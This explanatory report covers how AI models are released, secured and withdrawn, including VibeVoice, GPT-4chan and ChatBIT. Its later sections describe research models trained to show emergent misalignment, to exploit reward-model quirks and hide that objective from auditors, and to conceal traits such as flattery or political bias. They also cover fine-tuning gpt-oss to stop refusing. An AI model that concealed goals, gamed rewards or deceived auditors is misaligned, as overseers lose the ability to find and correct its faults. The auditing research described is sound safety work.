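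No government could have done this to LLaMA in March 2023. An order to Meta would have stopped new downloads from Meta, but the torrent would have kept running. The same power also harms honest users, though. A researcher who relied on Fable 5 in June lost access in the middle of their work, for reasons that had nothing to do with them, while someone with downloaded weights could have kept working.

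Anthropic has since given more users access. In August it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that Mythos 5 was available in its security product. In October it reorganised its vetting of security professionals into three levels of access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The models that anyone can use block most cybersecurity work, but approved users face fewer blocks.

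Hosting a model lets a company put different filters around one set of weights. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2, both released on 9 November, are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards for cybersecurity and biology that Mythos lacks, and organisations have to apply for Mythos. If Anthropic published Fable's weights, anyone able to run them could leave out the filters, much as people did with Alpaca's. Restricting Mythos therefore works only while Anthropic also keeps Fable's weights secret.

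### Protecting the weights on the server

Keeping weights on a server reduces the number of people who can leak them, but makes the server a more attractive target. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights. A company at the lowest level can keep out amateurs. The middle levels cover professional criminals, disloyal employees and routine operations by state hackers. At the highest level, a company should be able to withstand a determined attack by the most capable states.

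Most of the recommended measures reduce the number of ways the weights can leak. A company should keep few copies of the weights, encrypt them, and give as few employees as possible access. It can require two people to approve any access, so that one dishonest employee can't get the weights alone. It should also check its suppliers, since a contractor's login can bypass the other protections. It can also limit how fast data leave the server.

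A cap on the rate of outgoing data works because weights are much larger than the answers a model gives. At one megabyte per second, which is enough for a lot of text, copying Megatron-Turing NLG's 1.06 terabytes would take more than 12 days, and the company would have time to notice. Copying the smallest LLaMA would take less than four hours. A cap therefore protects large models better than small ones, and it doesn't prevent distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

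None of these measures protects a copy on someone else's computer. For LLaMA to be as secure in a university laboratory as on Meta's own servers, the laboratory would have needed the same controls, and few laboratories could have afforded them.

The restricted environment that the senators suggested would avoid this problem. Researchers would run their experiments on the developer's computers, where they could examine or fine-tune the model and take away their results but not the weights. That would suit much interpretability research. The developer would have to pay for the computers and check what leaves them, and would decide who may study its model and for how long. Because the developer could end their access, researchers looking for faults that would embarrass it have some reason to prefer their own copy of the weights.

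## What happens when a published research model is misused?

If someone misuses a downloadable model, the developer can close any demo it runs, delete the files from public sites, make the next version safer or try to enforce the licence. Microsoft did the first three after it released VibeVoice, a speech generator, in August 2025. These steps made the original model harder to find and use, but people had already copied it, and copies were still online a year later.

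### A speech generator for research

VibeVoice can turn a script into a 90-minute conversation between up to four speakers. Many earlier systems could handle only one or two speakers. A language model follows the dialogue, and a smaller network produces the sound by removing noise in steps, much as GLIDE does with pictures.

The *VibeVoice Technical Report* explains that heavy compression makes the long recordings possible. The system reduces 24,000 sound measurements per second to 7.5 units. Ninety minutes of speech therefore takes 90 × 60 × 7.5 = 40,500 units, within the roughly 65,000 the model can process at once.

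A user could also give the model a short recording of a voice to imitate, which is useful for making a podcast but also for impersonating someone. Microsoft published the model on 25 August for "research and development purposes only", according to the project's GitHub page, *VibeVoice* (2025). A larger version with 7 billion weights followed a day later.

Microsoft's model card for VibeVoice prohibited cloning a real person's voice without recorded consent, presenting the output as a genuine recording, and creating live deepfakes on phone or video calls. It also listed three safeguards: the software added a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark to every recording, and Microsoft logged requests to look for patterns of abuse. The logging presumably covered only requests to Microsoft's own servers. Jinstudio's *VibeVoice*, a copy of the smaller model, still describes all three safeguards.

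### What Microsoft did and didn't disclose

On 4 September, ten days after the release, Microsoft deleted the code and the larger model. It restored the project page the next day without the code, saying it had discovered "instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". *VibeVoice-TTS*, Microsoft's documentation for the model, has the line "Disabled due to widespread misuse" in place of installation instructions.

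Neither text describes the misuse. Microsoft did not say whether people had cloned voices, how many cases it found, how it found them or whether anyone lost money. The scale is unclear because "instances" could mean a handful, while "widespread" suggests many more. Statistics of the kind promised in the model card would answer some of these questions.

Impersonation is a reasonable guess at what the misuse was, though Microsoft has not confirmed it. The best clue is that the company's next speech generator came without free voice cloning, partly "to mitigate deepfake risks" (Microsoft, 2025).

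Microsoft also changed its account of the withdrawal. A backup of the project, PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), preserves the original notice. In it, Microsoft promised to keep the page disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Nobody could meet that condition once other people had the files. In the current notice, Microsoft says only that it removed the code.

### The copies that remained

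The person who made that backup saved the code about two days before Microsoft deleted it, and also saved the models. Another group, vibevoice-community (2025), set up a replacement project on the day of the deletion. The project offers both sizes of the model and has added tools for fine-tuning them to new languages and voices. One copy of the larger model that was still on Hugging Face in August 2026 includes Microsoft's original advice on responsible use.

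Microsoft itself withdrew only part of the release. In August 2026 people could still download the smaller model's weights from Microsoft's Hugging Face page, *VibeVoice-1.5B*. The weights take up 5.4 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The community project lists voice cloning as a feature of both sizes, so Microsoft was still distributing a model with that ability. It may have thought the smaller model was less convincing, since its documentation calls the larger one more stable, but it gave no explanation.

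The research also stayed public. The paper was accepted for a talk at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and Hugging Face lists 85 models that cite it. Deleting the code made the work harder to reproduce from official sources, but the unofficial copies were useful to both honest researchers and fraudsters.

### A version with fixed voices

On 3 December 2025, three months after the withdrawal, Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime. The model starts speaking about 0.3 seconds after it receives text, fast enough for a phone call. Fraudsters would find that speed useful, so it became more important whose voices the model could imitate.

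The original model could turn a user's recording into numbers that describe the voice. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B*, the new model comes with a set of voices already in that form, but without the component that makes new ones. It still includes the disclaimer and the watermark. Anyone who needs a custom voice has to ask the team, so Microsoft now controls access to the riskiest feature while leaving the rest open to everyone.

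By mid-December Microsoft had added experimental voices in nine more languages and 11 styles of English. These voices meet many ordinary needs but are less useful to someone who studies voice cloning itself, for example to build a detector.

### Earlier withdrawals

Three earlier releases ended in withdrawals for quite different reasons. The table compares them with VibeVoice.

| Model | Stated purpose | Trigger | Time to withdrawal | What remained |
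|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, June 2022 | Academic research, though its maker also called the project a prank | Protests from other researchers | Restricted within days, then removed | Copies on other sites |
| Galactica, November 2022 | Summarising and organising scientific knowledge | False and offensive answers | Three days, for the demo only | Code and weights |
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | Sharing a strong open-weight language model | A missed toxicity test | Hours | Re-uploaded copies |
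| VibeVoice, August 2025 | Research on long spoken dialogue | Misuse that Microsoft did not specify | Ten days, for the code and larger model | The smaller model's weights and copies of the rest |

Meta trained Galactica on material that included 48 million scientific papers. The public demo often produced confident nonsense, and Meta closed it on 17 November 2022 after an outcry. Joelle Pineau, who helped lead Meta's AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that the company wanted to make sure people "were not misled into using it". Pineau thought users had mistaken a research project for a product, and noted that Meta had published no guide to responsible use. ChatGPT also tended to invent facts when OpenAI launched it two weeks later, but OpenAI warned users about this and kept the service open.

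Galactica remained available after Meta closed the demo. In a notice quoted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the team offered the models to researchers who wanted to reproduce the results. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) pointed out in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that anyone could still use the code. The largest version, with 120 billion weights, was still on Hugging Face in July 2026.

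After complaints about its Galactica demo, Meta made researchers apply for the weights of its next model, LLaMA. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the application form on the reaction to Galactica. The weights leaked a week after LLaMA's release.

GPT-4chan is the clearest case of harmful use, and its own maker was responsible. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from a 4chan board known for racist and antisemitic abuse. According to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, Kilcher's bots then wrote more than 30,000 posts on the same board without identifying themselves as bots. Kilcher published the model on Hugging Face but not the code for the bots.

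Hugging Face first tried to keep the model available for research. In comments collected by the AI Incident Database, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company had disabled the tool for trying the model on its website but would leave the files up. As the protests continued, the company hurriedly built a way to limit downloads to approved users, then soon blocked the model altogether. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

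Kilcher replied that nobody had shown a concrete harm, and that existing models could do anything GPT-4chan could. This is a marginal-risk argument like OpenAI's for GLIDE, but it is weaker here. Although GPT-J and the collection of 4chan posts were both public, The Gradient pointed out that a finished model saved work for people who could program but knew little about AI. Kilcher's project had taken about three months. The lack of a documented victim after a few days also proved very little.

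The research value was modest too. Kilcher stressed that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. GPT-3 did worse than random guessing on the test's multiple-choice questions because it had learned the misconceptions. GPT-4chan also scored below chance, so its small advantage may only mean that it answered more randomly. The model could still have helped researchers build hate-speech detectors, but Kilcher could have sent it to them on request, as with the records of the bots' conversations.

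Liang and Reich (2022), two Stanford professors, wrote a statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of the model, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. Pineau signed it, as did Hashimoto, who later supervised Alpaca. Liang and Reich accepted that researchers might have good reasons to train a model on toxic text, but they objected to Kilcher releasing bots among people who didn't know what they were talking to.

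In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft's Asian laboratory published WizardLM-2, their fine-tuned version of an open-weight Mistral model, without the toxicity test that Microsoft required. Android Authority reported that they apologised on social media, saying they were "unfamiliar with the new release process". According to a report excerpted by Slashdot, a company board had to approve every model and tested whether it would produce violent or disturbing content.

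Microsoft removed WizardLM-2 within hours, but 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* found that several people had already downloaded and re-uploaded it. The hosting company OctoAI had also put it on its own service and kept offering it after the withdrawal. Nobody had reported any misuse. Microsoft was correcting a procedural mistake, and the model might well have passed the safety test it had missed.

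### A military chatbot built on Llama

Meta did not withdraw anything in the ChatBIT case. Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had built ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions, on one of Meta's Llama models. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, traced two of the three institutions involved to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence, and hoped later to try it in planning and command decisions.

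Meta's terms prohibited military use. Its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, called any use by the Chinese army "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Another spokesperson said the role of a "single, and outdated" American model was irrelevant, given China's own spending on AI. Meta had a point, but by the same reasoning, its ban on military use didn't achieve much.

The reports differ on which Llama model the researchers used. Reuters first named Llama 2, which people could download by accepting Meta's terms, but a later version of the story, in Pakistan Today, refers to an earlier model. If the researchers used the original LLaMA, it was probably a leaked copy.

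ChatBIT was probably of little use to an army. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, examined the researchers' paper and was impressed that ChatBIT had beaten Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned Llama. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described a US Army laboratory and Vicuna did not. But a model trained on military dialogues should beat a general one on military questions, and the test did not include the best models of 2024. Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University, called ChatBIT a "simple Q and A bot" and noted that newer Chinese models were better than its base model, according to Mobile World Live.

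Pineau also doubted the tool because the researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogues, which Pineau called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train other models. That comparison is a little unfair to a fine-tuned model, since Alpaca needed only about half as many examples. But such a small dataset would not make a weak model good at planning a battle.

Cheung describes another Chinese study that looked more practical, in which the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to help choose how to jam enemy radar. In one simulation, the model raised the jamming strategies' scores by about 25% to 31%. A simulation is still far from a working weapon, and the researchers could presumably have used another language model.

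Days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies, even though its standard licence prohibited military use (Fortune, 2024). Meta could waive its own terms, but it had no practical way to enforce them against a foreign army. Gizmodo's *Open Source Bites Back* concluded that the company had no recourse.

### Which remedies worked?

Closing the demo worked for both Galactica and Alpaca, but mainly against casual users, who can't or won't install a model themselves. If the main danger is that the public will trust false answers, as with Galactica, closing the demo solves much of the problem.

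All of these models continued to circulate after their files were deleted. Even quick deletion doesn't prevent this, as people copied WizardLM-2 within a few hours. Deletion probably still discourages some users, who have to find an unofficial copy and decide whether to trust it, but nobody seems to have measured how many give up.

A hosting site can do more than the developer because it can also refuse copies uploaded by other people. Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan's original page but left at least one copy of VibeVoice's larger model online. Meta objected on copyright grounds when someone re-uploaded LLaMA, but Microsoft could hardly do the same for VibeVoice because it had released the model under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the files.

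Changing the next version worked better. In July 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* page on Hugging Face showed about 649,000 recent downloads of the real-time model and 35,100 of the older 1.5B model. These counts include automated downloads and leave out copies on other pages, but they suggest that most people who wanted a Microsoft speech generator were content with the real-time model, which couldn't clone voices. Anyone who wanted to clone a voice could still use the older model.

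A licence can deter companies, as LLaMA's probably did, but Meta's terms did not stop ChatBIT. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, found that enforcing Meta's military ban "remains a challenge". Cheung called such restrictions "paper tigers".

Microsoft's most effective change would have achieved more in the first release. If VibeVoice had come out in August with fixed voices, and with cloning only for researchers who asked, people would have had no official cloning model to copy. Microsoft knew the risk, since its model card already prohibited impersonation. It could still publish what it found in those ten days to help other developers, who now have to guess which uses to guard against.

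## Why do safety researchers publish models with deliberate flaws?

Some safety researchers deliberately train a model to have a fault, such as a hidden goal or a habit it denies, and publish it so that others can study the cause or test ways of finding it. They have found that current detection methods often fail. The published models are mostly too weak to add much danger. The bigger problem is probably that artificial faults can be easier to find than natural ones.

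Researchers call a deliberately flawed model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments. In 2023 Anthropic researchers argued for the approach in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Misalignment is model behavior that developers and users don't want. The researchers saw almost no strong evidence about the most worrying kind, in which a dishonest AI tricks the people training it, so they proposed creating such failures under controlled conditions. An implanted flaw is also better than a natural one for testing diagnostic methods, because researchers already know the right diagnosis.

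### Insecure code and harmful answers

The best-known example came about by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI were studying how well models understand their own behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The examples contained no statement that the code was insecure.

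The fine-tuned model's self-ratings were 15 out of 100 for the security of its code and 40 for its alignment. Curious about these ratings, the researchers asked it about other subjects. Its answers included a claim that AIs should enslave humans and advice to a user who was fed up with her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

The results appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. The journal's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2026), reports that the model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions, the rate of misaligned answers was 5.9%, according to Quanta. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did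 so only when asked for code.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls. Training on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational, so insecure code alone doesn't explain it. The model seems to have learned something from the apparent intent of an assistant that gives people unsafe code without telling them.

In another version, the researchers included a trigger in the requests for insecure code. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that this model behaved normally until the trigger appeared in a question, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

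Betley and colleagues could not publish the altered GPT-4o, because OpenAI holds its weights. They did publish their training examples and an altered version of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which had shown the effect strongly. EleutherAI later fine-tuned the same Qwen model on insecure code and got no misaligned answers to the original questions, "for reasons we don't currently understand". Because the weights of Betley and colleagues' Qwen model are public, anyone can compare the two versions and look for the reason.

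### Cheaper examples

In June 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues published smaller, more reliable examples of such models. They trained them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports instead of insecure code. Quanta reports that these models gave malicious answers 40% of the time and were more coherent than the original model.

Turner's team could also produce the effect with very small changes to a model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a single rank-1 adapter is enough, the smallest form of LoRA, the method behind Alpaca-LoRA. Suppose one of a model's tables of weights has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all 16.8 million weights separately. A rank-1 adapter learns one number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in all, and changes each weight by the product of the numbers for its row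 and column. Researchers have a better chance of finding what causes the misbehaviour when they have so few numbers to search through.

The team released its models and training data, and other researchers have used them to look for a common cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Soligo and colleagues' finding that separately trained models shift their internal activations in nearly the same direction. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used Turner's data to train three models with 3 billion weights each. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one word to another. Of the five heads that contributed most to the misaligned direction in each model, three were the same in all three.

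Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of those five heads with the original model's. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. Replacing random heads had much less effect. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test used only nine questions. The two researchers, at a university in Lahore, could run the test because the materials were public and the models were small.

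OpenAI has studied emergent misalignment in its own models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in fine-tuned versions. Training a misaligned model on 200 harmless examples also removed the problem. Outsiders can't look inside GPT-4o, but *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single pattern produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

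### How solid is the effect?

Researchers still disagree about the cause, and some of the measured rates are unreliable. Most studies use another language model to judge the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned.

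A rate of 5 or 6% may therefore partly reflect the disruption that any unusual training causes. Disruption is a less convincing explanation for a rate of 40%, or for the difference between training on insecure code and training on the same kind of code with an educational purpose. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found the effect brittle, and suggests that superficial features of the training data may be partly responsible. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that the model has only lost the inhibitions that OpenAI trained into it, rather than turned evil.

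### Models that hide a habit

A model that praises Nazis is easy to catch, so research on auditing, the search for a model's hidden faults, needs models with subtler flaws. Anthropic trained a model with a secret objective and asked four teams to identify that objective, and three succeeded. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They published the result because they thought auditing research would benefit from more public examples.

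The rebuilt model's objective is to get high scores from a reward model, a program that rates answers during training. The researchers fine-tuned it on invented documents describing 52 quirks of these programs, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these quirks, and it also exploited some that they had left out of this stage. Finally, they trained it to conceal its objective, and their automated questioning then almost never got it to mention the quirks.

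Testing a detection method on one model can't show whether it works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, which include flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers trained each behaviour into some models with example conversations and into others with 40,000 invented documents describing it. They also trained each model not to admit its behaviour, using one of two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

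An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues a piece of raw text | 58.0% |
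| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The tool supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The tool pushes the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |

A second AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts for text completion, user sampling and prefilling. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these tools were no better than chatting. Honesty steering made things worse because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

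User sampling, in which the model writes a user's message, worked especially well on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely noticed this by chatting with the model. But when the model wrote a user's message, it often wrote as someone from Anthropic, because its training conversations had included such people. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different companies, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs for one version.

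Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest group had learned their behaviour from documents, while the hardest had learned it from conversations, and their training against admissions had used both examples of concealment to imitate and examples of confession to avoid. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These figures overstate how well a real auditor would do, since an auditor with ten different suspicions would still have to work out which one was right.

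### Publishing the findings without the model

OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker with more than a million dollars to spend on computing. They rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They also trained it to research biology problems on the web and to solve hacking challenges.

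The altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. It usually did slightly better than other open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged the altered model to be below the "High" risk level for biology and cybersecurity. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the ordinary gpt-oss.

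OpenAI did not release the altered weights and described its method only in outline. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that publishing the procedure could help attackers, but thought the benefits of openness outweighed the risk of sharing so little detail. They gave no separate reason for withholding the weights, though a likely one is that attackers who had them would not need the money, specialist data and expertise required to produce them.

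Training gave the insecure-code model a fault but no dangerous new ability. When Betley's team asked it for a napalm recipe, it refused. A criminal would prefer a model that reliably follows instructions to one that occasionally gives harmful advice.

Because the weights are withheld, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's attack was strong enough for a worst-case test. The researchers also didn't give rival models the same dangerous training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could do with those models. That makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which if anything supports OpenAI's conclusion.

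### The risks of publishing flawed models

Someone could use a flawed model by mistake. Featherless AI, a commercial hosting company, lists Betley's altered Qwen model as *Qwen Coder Insecure* (2025), and a programmer who skipped the description could end up with insecure software. The listing does warn that the model isn't intended for production use. Demand also seems low. The model's original page, Hugging Face's *Qwen Coder Insecure*, at one point showed two downloads in the previous month, although that count excludes copies elsewhere.

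Deliberate misuse is a greater concern with the methods than with the models. The published models are mostly small or built on older open-weight models, so they add little to what an attacker can already do. But *AuditBench* also includes the training data and a working method for making a model hide a political bias. Someone could apply these to a better model and offer it to the public as an ordinary assistant. Keeping the method secret would probably not stop a capable state, and publishing it lets defenders practise, but it also saves work for less capable attackers.

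The material could also end up in later models' training data. If 40,000 documents can teach Llama a bad habit, developers have reason to keep such documents out of the web data they train on. Vetter and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this concern when they traced the misaligned patterns in their models to web pages about villains, domination and harmful agents.

However, the documents would make up only a small part of a later model's training data. *AuditBench* used 14 × 40,000 = 560,000 documents, which at 1,000 tokens each would be about 1/18,000 of a 10-trillion-token training set. Llama, by contrast, was trained on them in a concentrated final stage. The documents also describe a fictional model called PRISM-4, and the researchers told Llama to act as PRISM-4 when they tested it. A later model without that instruction would be less likely to behave as the documents describe.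 Developers can also easily filter out known research files if the publishers label them clearly.

False confidence is harder to prevent. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 flawed models, including six from Turner's team. They compared each model's internal values with those of the original model on the first few tokens of ordinary web text. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference pointed to words such as "stocks" and "investments", even though the text was unrelated to finance. An AI agent given these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the subject of the training as one that could only chat with the model.

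The clues came from training a model on one narrow subject. A fault that develops during ordinary training, among millions of unrelated examples, may not leave any. The researchers could remove most of the clues by mixing in unrelated text, but this sometimes weakened the behaviour they wanted to implant. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues had the same problem in *Activation Oracles* (2025). They trained six models on Turner's data mixed with ordinary conversations, and only one was still clearly misaligned, in 18% of its answers.

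*AuditBench* reduces this problem by varying how the researchers implanted and concealed each behaviour, and the gap between 51.3% and 22.2% shows why that is necessary. Even so, someone chose the faults in all 56 models and trained them in. Developers could also test their tools on faults they have already found in their own products, but those tests would leave out any faults that nobody has managed to find.

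## How much harm and benefit have research releases added?

The best-documented harm from openly released models is sexual imagery made of people without their consent. It is hard to say how much of it stems from research releases, because many of the tools involved are apps and altered models that others built later. Small text models such as GPT-2 and Alpaca seem to have added little harm. The benefits are mostly to research, and nobody has measured them well either.

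### A method for judging added risk

OpenAI, Yannic Kilcher and Moonshot each defended a release partly by arguing that people could already do similar harm with other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this kind of argument into a method. They adapted its six steps from the way security specialists analyse threats to computer systems:

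1. Name the threat: who might misuse the model, how they would do it, and what skill and money they have.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The comparison can be with older tools or with a hosted model, whose filters may also fail.
5. Judge how easily people could build new defences, including ones that use open models.
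6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve.

The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Some studies of biological risk, for example, had shown that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet. The dangers described in the six incomplete studies may still be real, but those studies don't show that open models make them worse.

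Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, but the method doesn't always favour openness. The table applies it to two cases, and the column on images follows Kapoor and colleagues' analysis.

| Step | False news from a model like Alpaca | Sexual images from an open image model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A propagandist or spammer wants thousands of plausible posts | Someone wants to humiliate or blackmail a real person |
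| Existing risk | People write such posts by hand, and in 2023 OpenAI already sold access to a slightly better model | People use Photoshop; by 2020 one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| Existing defences | Platforms track accounts, timing and internet addresses | Platforms can take down known images |
| Added risk | Lower cost, and no company sees the requests | Users can fine-tune the model on one person, and can remove any filter |
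| New defences | Better detection of coordinated accounts | Removing models made for abuse, as well as the images |
| Main assumption | Spreading the posts is harder than writing them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

The added risk of false news looks small. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes an experiment with 8,221 people. AI-written propaganda raised agreement with its claims by 21.2 percentage points, and real covert propaganda raised it by 23. Propagandists therefore gained speed and lower costs, but not more persuasive text. Models trained with less computation also tend to be less persuasive, so a small model like Alpaca would probably be less persuasive than larger ones.

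Better models that hold conversations could change this. In another experiment, people who discussed trivia questions with an AI changed their beliefs by 17 points, compared with 9 points for those who talked to a human. A model could also argue with every voter individually, which would take more people than any propagandist can hire.

Images are different because an open model gives unskilled people an ability they didn't have. Once somebody has fine-tuned a model on pictures of a particular person and shared it, others can use it without knowing how to edit a photograph. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop. Exposing a fake sexual image also helps less than exposing a false news story, because the image can hurt its victim even if everyone knows that a computer made it.

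Voice cloning is closer to the image case, although a bank or a relative can check by calling back on a known number. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, and report that executives have sent fraudsters millions after such calls or videos. Commercial services clone voices too, so the risk that a model like VibeVoice adds depends partly on how carefully those services check for consent.

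The method's ratings go out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because they knew of no attacker who had used an open model for this successfully. That rating was reasonable then, but by the end of 2026 it was badly wrong, because the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was good at attacking software.

### GPT-2's nine-month release

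In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the larger versions because it worried that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abuse. It released the four versions one at a time, which made GPT-2 the first large test of staged release.

| Month in 2019 | Weights in the released version | Published alongside |
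|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on the model |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions and a simple detection program |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release so far |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detection program |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI used the time to have four outside groups study the larger versions before their public release. The partners could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research and had to report every four weeks. They also had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

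Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed news stories that GPT-2 had written as continuations of a real *New York Times* article. When the researchers picked the most readable stories, readers found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions both scored around 75%, statistically similar to real *Times* articles. In a later test without hand-picking, the largest version did better than the 774-million one, but the gap was smaller than between the 774-million and 355-million versions. Readers also tended to explain away the mistakes they noticed. So by August, when the 774-million version was out, OpenAI had already released most of the deceptive ability it was worried about.

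The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and the resulting models picked up each ideology fairly quickly. The University of Texas studied whether programs could still detect GPT-2's text after the model was fine-tuned, and the University of Oregon developed tests for bias.

OpenAI also worked on detecting text written by GPT-2. Its simple program could tell this text from human writing 88% of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% of the time for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A program based on RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, raised accuracy for the largest version to about 95%.

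Even 95% accuracy is less useful when machine text is rare, and OpenAI tested on equal amounts of human and machine text. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts come from a machine and the program is wrong about 5% of each kind. It catches 95 of the machine's posts but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so 83% of the posts it flags are human. Middlebury found a more practical approach with GROVER, a similar model from another laboratory. GROVER missed most text from the fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 but almost never flagged human text. If it flags even 1% or 2% of the posts from one group of accounts, a platform has good reason to investigate the group.

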